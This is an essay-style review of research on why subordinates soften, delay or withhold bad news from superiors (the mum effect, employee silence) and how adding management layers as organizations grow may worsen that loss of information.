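# Upward Information Distortion and the Mum Effect in Growing Organizations

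## What upward distortion is and how growth adds layers

Upward distortion is any change to a report on its way up a hierarchy that leaves the people above less accurately informed. Psychologists, communication scholars and economists have studied it, mostly in ordinary companies and mostly for bad news, such as a fault, a missed deadline or an objection that someone low in the organization knows about but someone higher up does not. It matters more in organizations that grow quickly, including AI developers, because growth tends to put more managers between those two people.

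Suppose an engineer tells her manager on Monday, "This test is failing and we do not know why." The manager hopes for a quick fix and waits until Thursday, then tells the director that one test is still open and the team is looking into it. The director has to fit eleven projects on a page and writes to the vice president, "Minor issues, on track." Although nobody has told an outright lie, the vice president, three levels above the engineer, now believes something about the project that the engineer would not agree with.

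The report went through three handoffs, each from a person to that person's superior. At the second, the manager left out the admission that nobody knew the cause, which was the part most worth knowing (omission). He also changed "failing" to "open" (softening) and held the news back for three days (delay). The director then put the schedule ahead of the fault (selective emphasis). Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, call softening through ambiguity or indirectness "equivocation" and pair it with silence as the two ways a subordinate avoids open disagreement with a boss.

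Shortening a report is not a fault in itself. Every hierarchy needs summaries, since no vice president can read what several hundred people write in a week. Fulk and Mani's *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships* follows an older usage in which distortion is the process of modifying messages on their way to a receiver, which makes every summary a distortion. It is more useful to call a summary distorted only if its reader would judge the situation differently after seeing the full report. By that test, "Minor issues, on track" distorts a report that could have been summarized almost as briefly as "One test fails, cause unknown, two people on it."

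The definition does not mention motive either, so it includes accidental errors. *Formal Communication Networks*, a textbook chapter, describes "serial transmission", in which a message gets garbled as it passes from person to person, as in the children's game of telephone. This can leave a vice president as badly informed as a nervous director can. But accidental errors should make things sound worse about as often as better, so they don't explain a steady drift toward good news. Most of the research tries to explain that drift.

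### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, information about problems or work-related opinions to someone higher in the organization. Silence means withholding such input. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against the speaker.

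Bisel and colleagues use "whistleblowing" to mean reporting a concern about business practices to an outside agency. They distinguish it from disagreement that a subordinate voices inside the organization, which the communication scholar Charles Redding named "boatrocking". Morrison (2022), in a later review also titled *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes external whistleblowing from voice. She also notes that the standard questionnaires have no items on raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. Research on voice is therefore much more useful for understanding the engineer's failing test than a concealed crime.

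### Two claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of upward distortion tend to conflate the claim that people hold back bad news from their superiors with the claim that additional layers of management increase the loss of information.

Bisel and colleagues cite a 2003 interview study in which 34 of 40 employees recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. The claim that layers add to this silence rests much more on argument. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken expect many levels of hierarchy to reinforce silence, because top managers in a tall organization have less contact with the people at the bottom and so trust them less. This is plausible, but they report no test of it. Bisel and colleagues propose that subordinates keep quiet more often when they perceive a large distance, in rank or closeness, between themselves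 and their supervisor. They too leave the idea for others to test, and it concerns the distance between one subordinate and one supervisor, not the number of such pairs in the chain.

Even if people hold back bad news, whether extra layers add to the loss depends on what the managers in the middle do with what they hear. If the engineer had said nothing, the whole loss would have occurred at the first handoff, and the number of managers above her would have made no difference. If the director had once been an engineer, distrusted the phrase "still open", and walked over to ask, an extra layer would have repaired the report.

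### How headcount turns into layers

A layer is one level of management above the people who do the work, and the head of the organization counts as a layer. Suppose every manager has a span of control of 8, meaning eight direct reports. The head manages 8 people, those 8 manage 64, and those 64 manage 512 staff, which makes three layers. A fourth layer raises the number of staff to 4,096.

In general, L levels of managers with a span of s cover N = s^L staff, so L = log N / log s. Headcount must therefore grow by a factor of s, here eightfold, to add one layer. Growth by a factor of g adds log g / log s layers, so a company that triples its staff adds log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. Since layers come in whole numbers, in practice either some divisions add a level and others do not, or the whole company was close enough to a threshold for tripling to add a full layer.

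The result depends on the span, though less than one might think:

| Span of control | Staff under three levels | Staff under four levels | Layers added by tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 216 | 1,296 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 512 | 4,096 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 20,736 | 0.44 |

The typical span for American managers falls within this range. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, puts the average number of direct reports at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. The median is only five or six, because a few very large teams pull the average up. Thirteen percent of managers oversee 25 people or more, while 66 percent manage fewer than 10. A span of 8, between the median and the average, is a fair round number.

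The arithmetic suggests that growing firms add layers, and the best large body of data on this comes from *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015), which covers most of French manufacturing between 2002 and 2007. The paper sorts each firm's employees into at most four layers by job category: production and clerical workers, supervisors, senior staff, and paid owners or directors. From one year to the next, 12.65 percent of firms added layers and 13.68 percent dropped them, in most cases by a single layer. Firms that added a layer had usually been growing faster than their peers in the two years before, perhaps because they were approaching a size at which the old structure no longer worked.

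Layers came sooner in these firms than a span of 8 would predict. Firms with one layer used an average of 7,656 hours of work a year, which is about four people. Firms with four layers used 211,098 hours, or about 110 people at the same hours per head. Size therefore grew 28-fold over three added layers, roughly tripling with each one. However, Caliendo and colleagues inferred the layers from payroll job categories, and nobody checked who reported to whom. A firm counts as having a layer if it pays for even a single hour of work in that category. Because the count stops at four layers, the French data cannot show what happens when a company grows from 500 people to 5,000. They do suggest that half a layer per tripling is a low estimate for small firms.

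Caliendo and colleagues interpret their data through an economic theory of why layers exist. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest to a manager, who solves some of those and passes the remainder further up. A new layer at the top adds a large salary but lets everyone below get by with less knowledge, which lowers total costs once the firm is large enough. The theory includes the cost of the manager's time, but not the possibility that a worker would rather not mention a problem. If such workers are common, adding a layer may cost a firm more than the theory predicts.

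Growth can also happen without new layers. The company with 512 staff could triple to 1,536 under the same three levels of managers if it widened the average span from 8 to about 11.5. Many firms have moved in this direction. The average number of layers in the French sample fell from 2.60 to 2.51 over the five years, and Harter describes large technology companies cutting middle managers and enlarging teams. A wider span avoids a handoff, but it leaves each manager less time for each person, and the typical manager in Gallup's data already spends 40 percent of the working week on tasks other than managing. An engineer whose manager has no time to listen may be no better off than one with an extra layer of management above them.

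### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on the two claims, and each is blind somewhere.

Laboratory experiments established the mum effect, which is people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good news. Because researchers randomly assign participants good or bad news to deliver, these experiments can show that the news itself causes any difference in what people pass on. However, the participants are often strangers who will never meet again, and the person receiving the news cannot block anyone's promotion.

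Surveys and interviews reach people who do have bosses and careers, but the results depend on memory, candor, and very much on how the question is worded. In the interview study that Bisel and colleagues cite, 34 of 40 employees (85 percent) said yes, but the question was whether something had happened even once. *Formal Communication Networks* reports that 42 percent of people admit to withholding information on purpose when they have nothing to gain or something to lose by sharing it. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of the lowest-ranking supervisors believed that their company encouraged open expression of opinion. That figure describes the atmosphere but doesn't show how many reports went missing. Morrison and Milliken also give 85 percent for their own interviews with working MBA students. They were two of the three researchers behind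 the study of 40 employees, so both 85 percent figures may come from the same interviews, and it would be unwise to count them twice.

When company records preserve successive versions of a report, a researcher can directly compare what the engineer wrote with what the vice president read, which interviews don't allow. Companies rarely open such files, and the files contain only what people wrote down. Payroll records like the French ones are plentiful, but they show only the layers of an organization and not the messages that passed through them.

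Accident inquiries give the most complete account of what happened to a single warning, because investigators can compel testimony and trace the warning from person to person. But inquiries follow disasters. Nobody holds one for the many projects where a manager softened a warning and nothing broke, or where the warning arrived intact and somebody fixed the fault. An inquiry can therefore show how one organization lost a warning, but not how often that happens or whether a flatter organization would have done better.

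Silence is hard to measure with any of these methods because it leaves no record. Under Morrison's definition, an employee is silent only if she withholds something, but from outside she looks the same as an employee with nothing to report. To count silences, a researcher must therefore first find out what people knew. Employees who kept quiet because they feared telling their boss may not trust a questionnaire from their employer. Asking the boss doesn't help either, since Morrison and Milliken argue that top managers may not notice that they lack information and may take silence for a sign of consensus and success.

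How often people speak up is a poor measure of how much they withhold. A meta-analysis in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, statistically pools earlier studies and indicates that voice and silence vary independently. How much people speak depends more on whether they expect to have an impact, while how much they withhold depends more on psychological safety. An employee can send her manager a dozen suggestions a month and still keep back the one thing the manager most needs to hear. A full suggestion box therefore shows that employees speak up, but not that they share the information managers need.

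In 1950 the social psychologist Leon Festinger discussed how people's place in a hierarchy, and their wish to rise in it, shape what they communicate upward. Industrial studies took up the idea in the following decades. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* reports that Read found in 1962 that subordinates with more upward mobility communicated less accurately with those above them, and that Athanassiades linked distortion in 1973 to insecurity and the drive to get ahead. Athanassiades treated distortion as a tool that subordinates use to reach their own goals. In 1978 O'Reilly found only weak statistical support for the link with ambition and concluded that ambition explains little. After 2000, when Morrison and Milliken published the longer academic version of their argument, attention moved from the ambitious individual who shades a report to whole workforces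 that say nothing. That field has grown fast, and for her 2022 review Morrison found 158 papers from just eight years of the leading journals.

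## Why people hesitate to deliver bad news to anyone

People hold back bad news even from strangers who have no power over them. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in a 1970 experiment with 36 participants. They called the result the mum effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

Participants in Rosen and Tesser's experiment thought they had come to compare deodorants, according to *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the behavioral-science consultancy The Decision Lab. While each participant worked, a second experimenter came in and said that someone called Glenn Lester should phone home at once. Half the time there was "very good" news for him, and half the time "very bad" news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester. Soon Lester, who was secretly working for them, walked in to start the task. If a participant mentioned only the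 call, he asked whether they knew anything else about it. Rosen and Tesser counted how many people told him about the message, how many also said whether the news was good or bad, and whether they did so before or after he asked.

Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, report that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester that he had a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also told him it was good. When it was bad, only 26 percent told him it was bad, even after he asked. Those percentages fit 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message, so a weaker sense of duty does not explain the difference.

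Almost everyone passed on the message, but they left out the one word Lester needed to know what to expect. Similarly, the manager in the earlier example mentioned an open test but not that its cause was unknown. Counting only whether messages arrived would not have revealed the omission.

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people simply dislike talking about bad news. A participant sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom was expecting news. Both left, a call came with the news, and one of them returned. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85 percent of participants explained that the call had come and what kind of news it was. The reluctance therefore depends on whether the news affects the listener.

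Evidence from outside the laboratory is much thinner. Tesser, Rosen and Tesser (1971) found that workers at a disability aid agency took longer to communicate refusals than approvals. But applicants were not randomly assigned to refusal, and a refusal may need a second signature or a carefully worded letter, so the extra time could reflect paperwork rather than reluctance. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) lists the study among the demonstrations of the mum effect, but it is better treated as suggestive evidence.

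### Reluctance about bad news or eagerness about good news

Rosen and Tesser compared bad news only with good news, so their result could also occur if people treated bad news like any other message and were unusually keen to share good news. An experiment would need to include neutral news to distinguish this from reluctance to share bad news.

Dibble ran such an experiment for the 2008 dissertation and published it with Timothy Levine as *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010). The experiment used 114 pairs of students. One student took a "social perception test", which supposedly measured skill at reading body language. The other, the sender, typed the answers into a laptop, which displayed a random score between 10 and 90 percent with a label of superior, average or inferior. The test-taker sat waiting across the desk, and a camera recorded how long the sender took to start speaking.

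| Score shown | Delay before speaking | How good the news seemed (1–7) | Felt reluctance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2.15 seconds | 6.57 | 1.75 |
| Average | 2.79 seconds | 4.94 | 2.70 |
| Inferior | 3.85 seconds | 2.43 | 4.48 |

Senders delayed bad news more than neutral news and neutral news more than good news, so both explanations seem to be partly right. The kind of news accounted for 29 percent of the variation in delay (η² = .29), a large effect by the standards of social psychology.

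The bigger gap is between average and inferior scores, but this may not mean that reluctance is the stronger force, because senders saw an average score as mildly good news rather than neutral. The delay grew by about 0.4 seconds for each point worse that senders rated the news, both above and below the average score. People seem to slow down steadily as news worsens, and Dibble found no sign of a threshold at which they start treating it as bad.

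The experiment is good evidence that people hesitate, although the average delays differed by less than two seconds. It cannot show how often people would stay silent if they could, because the sender could hardly keep the score secret with the test-taker sitting opposite.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

In 1975 Tesser and Rosen listed six possible reasons for the mum effect, including guilt and uncertainty about whether it is appropriate to pass on bad news. Later experiments mostly concern five explanations, each of which predicts that people will hesitate less under different conditions.

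| Why people might hesitate | When they should hesitate less |
|---|---|
| To protect their own image | When nobody can see or identify them |
| To spare the recipient | When the news will not upset the listener |
| To avoid feeling bad themselves | When they do not have to share in the recipient's distress |
| To be polite | When the listener does not expect tact |
| To plan a difficult message | When someone else has already written the words |

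Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different practical consequences. Anonymity should help people who are afraid of looking bad, but it does little for someone who wants to spare a colleague's feelings. A standard form should help mainly people who don't know how to word the news.

### Protecting one's own image

The strongest support for the image explanation comes from an experiment by Bond and Anderson (1987), described by Dibble. Participants told a stranger that he had done well or badly on an intelligence test. Some believed the stranger could see them, and others believed he could not. Only those who believed they were visible and had to report a failure hesitated; the other three groups did not differ. If people hesitated because they felt sorry for the test-taker, they should have hesitated out of sight as well. Bond and Anderson concluded that people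 display reluctance for their audience "lest they seem callous and cruel."

People have some reason to worry about how they come across when they deliver bad news. In one experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, participants who imagined receiving bad biopsy results thought less of the nurse who told them, but not of a second nurse who only scheduled the next appointment.

Dibble objects that Bond and Anderson used strangers, who would be expected to feel little sympathy for each other, and that people who cannot see each other are also less likely to pick up each other's feelings. Visibility may therefore have affected more than concern for image. A field experiment also fits the image explanation poorly, because its participants had no audience to impress. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public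 transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad news, though only if the message was important, and not in Madrid. However, eagerness could again explain the result, since finders may just have been keener to do a stranger a favor when the news was good.

To address the problem of using strangers, Dibble included friends in an experiment later published as *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013). In each of 165 pairs of female students, one took an earlier version of the social perception test and the other scored it. The experimenter secretly swapped each answer sheet for one that would score either 30 or 85 percent, and instructions warned that a low score might mean social awkwardness. The scorer marked the sheet, walked to the other room and gave the result to the test-taker, who was either a close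 friend or a stranger.

People with bad news took an average of 137 seconds to start speaking, compared with 100 seconds for those with good news (η² = .22, r = .47). When the news was bad, people started about 14 seconds sooner with a friend than with a stranger. This fits the image explanation, since a close friend already knows what you are like, and the published paper found the data more consistent with self-presentation. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = .13). People who scored higher on empathy also took slightly longer overall (r = .16), which points toward sparing the recipient, so the study does little to settle which explanation is better.

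The 37-second gap includes the time spent marking, because the stopwatch started when scorers received the answer sheet. Scorers who had to deliver low scores reported double-checking the answers much more often. Eleven scorers told the test-taker that they doubted the test or its result ("It's probably rigged"), and all eleven were delivering bad news. Asking for a second look is normally good practice, but if people do it only for bad results, it delays and softens bad news while looking like diligence.

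Scorers also teased their friends. Of the 45 who had bad news for a friend, 27 made fun of her, one by saying "Some bad news. You're an idiot!" Only 4 of the 42 who had bad news for a stranger did anything similar. The effect of closeness was therefore much clearer in how people delivered bad news than in how long they took to deliver it, and a joke can convey the facts without softening them.

### Sparing the recipient, and oneself

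In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) came to a different conclusion from the dissertation nine years earlier. Students imagined that a close friend needed 75 percent on an exam to graduate on time and that they had accidentally seen the friend's score. In the scenario, the friend then asked about the score in person, by text or by email. Dibble analyzed 309 responses after excluding 51 people who could not correctly recall how the friend had contacted them.

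On a seven-point scale, the average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Whether the friend had passed or failed accounted for 53 percent of the variation in reluctance. People were equally reluctant whether the friend was present or had sent an email, although the image explanation predicts more reluctance in person. In a regression, fear of distressing the friend was by far the strongest predictor of reluctance (β = .79). Fear of blame mattered a little (β = .12), and fear of making a bad impression had no significant effect.

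The coefficient of .79 probably makes sympathy look more important than it is. The regression combined people who had good news with people who had bad news. Only news of a failed exam is distressing, so fear of causing distress will correlate with reluctance across the two groups even if it does not cause the reluctance. The scenario also made fear of blame unlikely to matter, because the messenger clearly had no part in the friend's failure.

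Another analysis, of two samples with 138 and 229 people, tested whether particular worries account for the link between bad news and hesitation (mediation). The results were consistent with this for two worries, distressing the recipient and ending up in a bad mood oneself. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone who expects the recipient to be upset usually expects to feel bad about it too.

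People may delay bad news for their own comfort even when the recipient wants to hear it first. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes an experiment in which people gave or received a mix of good and bad results from a personality test. A slight majority of the givers preferred to start with the good news, generally because they were uncomfortable starting with the bad, but more than three-quarters of the recipients wanted the bad news first.

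### Politeness and planning

Besides fear or sympathy, planning and politeness may also make people hesitate before giving bad news. "You did badly" may take longer to compose than "you did well", and a pause lets the listener prepare and shows that the speaker takes no pleasure in the news. Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015), in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, tried to separate planning from politeness in two experiments with 135 and 138 senders. Some senders had a script and others had to find their own words. If planning were the whole explanation, a script should remove the extra delay. Both experiments supported politeness, and the second also supported planning. A template for bad news might therefore reduce the hesitation, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

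### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Bond and Anderson timed what people did in front of someone else, while Dibble's 2017 study asked people how they would feel. Feelings and actions are only loosely related. Someone can feel terrible for a friend and still tell her promptly, or feel very little and pause out of good manners. In Dibble's study, the kind of news accounted for 53 percent of the variation in reluctance, but only 11 percent of the variation in how likely people said they were to share the score. Among the 114 pairs with the laptop, it accounted for 49 percent of the variation in felt reluctance and 29 percent of the variation in actual delay.

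Questionnaires can also be biased. According to The Decision Lab, Bond and Anderson suspected that people say they stay silent out of concern for others because this makes them look caring. If so, people will report sympathy more often than concern for their own image, whichever actually motivates them.

Dibble also argues that earlier studies confused whether the reluctance is public or private with whether it serves the messenger or the recipient. A sender who hesitates only when someone is watching may be protecting herself or helping the recipient keep their dignity, since both require an audience. Bond and Anderson's experiment is therefore better evidence that hesitation is public than that it is selfish.

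The motive probably also depends on the listener. People have little affection to protect when they talk to a stranger, but they do have a first impression to make. With a close friend, whose opinion of them is largely settled, they care more about the distress the news will cause. This would explain why studies using strangers in a laboratory and studies using imagined friends gave different answers. No experiment has compared all five explanations across different relationships with the same measure of behavior.

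### What a false test score leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments used students, and most used invented news. This allows a clean comparison between good and bad news but leaves out three things that matter in organizations.

The first is a lasting relationship. A colleague who keeps quiet may have to explain months later why she said nothing, which gives her a reason to speak that the students lacked. She also has more to lose if the conversation goes badly. Even the friends in Dibble's experiment were discussing a test that mattered little to their friendship.

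The students also bore no blame for the bad news, since they did not cause the low score or the failed exam. An engineer who reports a fault may have built the part that failed, or may be implicating a colleague. Fear of blame was a weak predictor in the 2017 study, but that is no reason to expect it to be weak when the messenger may be at fault.

The third omission is power, and having it can reverse the usual pattern. Head and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisher (1979) in which superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had performed poorly than when the subordinate had done well. In their own study, 35 students played middle managers who had to pass on budget decisions to the supervisors below them. Head and colleagues expected the students to send refusals by memo, but they chose to meet face to face significantly more often than to phone or write. The students had explicit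 instructions to deliver the news, and they outranked the recipients. A subordinate with bad news for a boss usually has neither advantage, and we cannot predict from the mum effect alone how much more she will hold back.

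## What changes when the listener is the boss

A manager who hears that a test is failing can send help, but he can also think less of the engineer who built the part. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, explains this conflict through agency theory, a branch of economics about people who work on someone else's behalf. The superior wants performance and the subordinate wants rewards such as a raise, yet the superior often relies on the subordinate for the information needed to judge that performance. The students who carried test scores to strangers didn't face this conflict, because the strangers did not set their pay.

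The news may reflect on the manager too, for instance if he has already promised the director a date. Bisel and colleagues call the result the "hierarchical mum effect", in which subordinates who are reluctant to disagree with a superior or deliver bad news go silent or become vague. People feel some of this reluctance even toward strangers, but a subordinate could also lose a salary and a career.

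### Ambition and trust

If people distort what they tell the boss to protect their careers, those who most want promotion should distort the most. William Read tested this in 1962 by examining how accurately superiors in industrial firms understood their subordinates' problems. Superiors knew less about the problems of subordinates who wanted to rise, especially when those subordinates did not trust them. An unsolved problem counts against someone's promotion, so ambitious subordinates have a reason to hide it, but admitting it is less risky when they trust their superior.

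In 1974 Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly examined three possible causes of distortion, namely the subordinate's ambition, the subordinate's trust in the superior, and the superior's influence over the subordinate's career. They confirmed that trust matters but found less support for the other two. This conflicts with Read's findings, though later summaries tend to blur the disagreement. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin cite both papers for the view that employees filter most when they are ambitious and distrustful, but add that the evidence is inconsistent.

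Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Read counts any gap between what the subordinate experiences and what the superior believes as poor communication. The subordinate may have hidden the problem, but the superior may also have failed to listen or never thought to ask a promising employee about difficulties. A study that relies on what employees admit can instead undercount distortion, because an ambitious person who slants reports has a strong reason to deny it.

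O'Reilly's experiments, published in 1974 and 1978, avoid both problems. Participants acting as subordinates received a set of items and chose which to send to their superior, so the researchers knew exactly what each sender had left out. Senders passed on favorable items more readily than unfavorable ones, and they withheld more when they did not trust the receiver. The 1978 paper, which added a field study, again found little evidence that ambition explained the distortion. But the laboratory was not a fair test of ambition, because nobody there could win or lose a promotion.

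The finding about trust is therefore the safer of the two. Hubbell traces the link between distrust and distortion or deception through studies by several researchers from 1956 to 1980. Career concerns may still matter, though. An employee who doesn't want a promotion still has a job to lose, which fits the link Athanassiades drew between distortion and insecurity. If both insecure and ambitious employees distort information, a questionnaire about ambition alone will miss many of those who do.

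The source of the trust is less clear. Hubbell draws on social exchange theory, which holds that people repay the treatment they receive, and cites Fulk and Mani's finding that subordinates withheld and distorted more when their superiors withheld information from them. But distortion could also reduce trust, because a subordinate who has been hiding a problem has good reason to be wary of a superior who might discover it.

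### What employees say they are afraid of

Milliken and colleagues ran the interview study mentioned earlier, in which 34 of 40 employees recalled an important issue they had felt unable to raise. They recruited the 40 from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher as an incentive. All worked full-time, in industries including finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and advertising, and had been in their jobs for an average of four years. The interviews lasted 25 to 45 minutes.

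Fifty-one percent of the interviewees said they were generally comfortable raising problems with their bosses, while 23 percent said they were not comfortable at all. The rest could speak only to some people or about some issues. Only six people had always felt able to speak, so at least 14 of the roughly 20 who were generally comfortable had also kept quiet at some point.

The interviewers asked openly about the reasons and then sorted the answers into categories. Most people gave more than one.

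| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Concern about harming or upsetting someone else | 20% | 8 |
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 30% | 12 |
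| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% | 8 |

The order isn't very meaningful, since the counts for fear of a label and fear of punishment differ by only three people. The two fears also overlap. Milliken and colleagues describe how a label can harm someone as a punishment would, without anyone deciding to punish her. Coworkers stop trusting a "complainer", leave her out of discussions and cooperate less, which hurts her work and then her chances of promotion. One consultant said she worried less about promotion than "will I become an outcast in the family?"

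Concern for others came up less often than concern for oneself. In Dibble's imagined exam, by contrast, fear of distressing the friend was the strongest predictor of reluctance. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that people focus more on protecting themselves when the listener has power over them. If Bond and Anderson were right that people overstate their sympathy, concern for others may have been even less common than reported here.

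People most often kept silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). One man at a non-profit said that when there were "holes in the research process", staff generally said nothing to the project directors. Ethical or fairness issues came up for 20 percent, and harassment or abuse for 17.5 percent. The speaker's own mistakes are not among the main categories, probably because the interviewers asked about issues that "concerned" people, which invites complaints more than admissions of error. The interviews therefore hardly cover the situation of the engineer whose own part is failing.

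Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. This matters because a manager might reasonably hope that if one person stays silent, another will speak. Suppose five people know about a fault and each has an even chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, all five will stay silent only about 3 percent of the time. If they share a reason for keeping quiet, such as a director known for his temper, all five could stay silent nearly half the time.

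The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviewees had to recall old decisions. Milliken and colleagues expect that if interviewees wanted to look good, they underreported their silence, because American MBA students like to think of themselves as outspoken. A more serious limitation is that the interviews focused on occasions when people stayed silent. The same people may have been just as afraid of being labeled when they did speak up, in which case the fear would not explain why they spoke up on some occasions and not others.

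### Feeling powerless

The most common reason in the table, low rank or inexperience, concerns the speaker's position rather than any particular consequence. In *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, Morrison and See summarize three studies of this that they ran with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold information, but this effect was significantly weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

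The model behind the studies draws on a theory that people with power pay more attention to rewards and act more freely, while people without it pay more attention to threats and hold back. These tendencies depend on how powerful someone feels relative to the people around her, so a promotion may not make a director much more candid if she now works mostly with vice presidents.

The three studies are more convincing together than any one would be alone. Surveys by themselves would be weak evidence, because a gloomy employee might describe herself as powerless, her boss as closed and herself as silent, and these answers would correlate even if none caused another. But gloom does not easily explain why powerlessness is less strongly linked to silence under an open supervisor, and the experiment does not depend on comparing cheerful employees with gloomy ones.

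In these studies, openness means how open employees think their manager is. A manager who considers himself approachable gains nothing if his staff disagree, and their opinion depends largely on how he responds to bad news. Openness did not cancel the effect of powerlessness, and even the most receptive boss still has the authority to write performance reviews.

### How tact can become ignorance

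Bisel and colleagues offer the most complete account of how these individual choices might damage a whole organization. They start from the sociological idea of "face", the public image people claim for themselves as deserving respect and being free from others' orders. In ordinary life people help one another keep face, which is why two strangers who nearly collide in a doorway both apologize. Employment changes this, because workers agree, in return for pay, to take instructions that would be insulting from a stranger.

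A supervisor needs to protect his own image of authority but has little need to protect his subordinates' images. A subordinate has to protect both her own image and her boss's, since looking foolish or embarrassing the boss can harm her career. Bisel and colleagues also propose that a subordinate's criticism threatens a supervisor more than a supervisor's criticism threatens a subordinate, because giving criticism is part of a supervisor's job but not a subordinate's.

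Some existing evidence fits this, such as how quickly the superiors in Fisher's experiment gave feedback on poor work. According to Morrison and Milliken, managers see negative feedback from below as less accurate and more threatening to their power than feedback from above. Bisel and colleagues cite research in which subordinates who defer to their supervisors and agree with them receive better ratings and, in turn, more pay and promotions. They concede that the effect of deference is hard to separate from that of job performance.

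The subordinate can avoid this problem by saying nothing or equivocating. Our engineer might tell her manager that "it could be worth another look at the test results at some point." She could later say that she raised the matter, and he could say that nobody told him the test was failing, and both would be telling the truth. Rank can also change how a subordinate understands a boss's remark. Bisel and colleagues describe a subordinate who treated a supervisor's seemingly optional suggestion as an order. A boss who is used to having his hints obeyed may not realize that a hint from a subordinate can be a warning.

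In the last step of the argument, the people with authority to change course never learn what those below them know, which Bisel and colleagues call "organizational ignorance". The organization then fails to adapt to changes in its market or correct faults in its own work. Bisel and colleagues note that hierarchy makes coordination easier when the instructions are sound, and they do not claim that it is bad in general.

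The paper presents all of this as nine untested propositions. Most describe what happens between two people, so a researcher could check them by observing supervisors and subordinates at work, as the paper recommends. The step from two people to the whole organization is harder to establish, and it holds only if senior people depend on the subordinate's words. A vice president who can see the failed test on a screen will know about it no matter how tactful the engineer and her manager have been.

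### Fear and futility

One reason ten of the 40 interviewees gave for staying silent was that speaking up would change nothing. They said things like "why bother". To a manager, this silence looks the same as silence caused by fear, but it has little to do with danger and needs a different remedy.

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to a calculation of expected costs and benefits, which one can write as a simple inequality. An employee speaks up if

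p × B > q × C + e

where p is the chance that someone acts on what she says, B is how much she values the result, q is the chance that she suffers for it, C is the cost to her if she does, and e is the effort and awkwardness of raising the matter at all. Fear means that q × C is high. Futility means that p is low.

Suppose the engineer values a fix at 10 and sees an even chance of getting it, so the expected benefit of speaking up is 5. She counts the effort as a loss of 1 and a reputation for complaining as a loss of 30. If she sees a 10 percent chance of getting that reputation, her expected loss is 4, and she speaks. If she comes to trust her manager less and now puts the risk at 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 7 and she keeps quiet out of fear. A firm promise of protection could persuade her to speak again. But if she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone will act,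 the expected benefit falls to 0.5, which is less than the effort alone, so she would stay silent even if she were certain that nobody would punish her.

Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, and so overestimate the risk of speaking up. Some people both fear the consequences and doubt that speaking up would help. One woman in financial services had heard how her boss dismissed a colleague with the same complaint, and concluded that she "wouldn't get anywhere and would only lose out".

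The best reason to treat fear and futility separately is the meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), described earlier. It linked speaking up mainly to expected impact and withholding mainly to psychological safety. This is puzzling at first, because speaking and withholding are two outcomes of one choice in the inequality, so fear and futility should affect both equally.

One possible explanation is that employees choose whether to speak up about many very different things. Most of what an engineer could say in a month, such as an idea for a better test schedule, carries almost no risk, so whether she says it depends on whether anyone listens. A few items, such as her doubts about the director's favorite project, are dangerous, and she decides whether to raise those based on the risk. How much she speaks up overall would then depend mostly on whether doing so seems futile, while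 what she knowingly holds back would depend mostly on fear. Memory may add to the difference, because an employee who drops an idea that seems pointless may soon forget it and never report it to a researcher as something she withheld.

If this is right, a manager who acts quickly on small suggestions will hear many more of them but may still not hear about the director's project. Protection from punishment should help more with the project, but only if people also believe that someone will act. Bisel and colleagues propose anonymous feedback, which reduces the fear of punishment. They expect it to help when top decision-makers use it "frequently and heedfully", which addresses the sense that speaking up is futile. An anonymous channel may stay empty because there is nothing to report or because staff have decided that nobody reads it.

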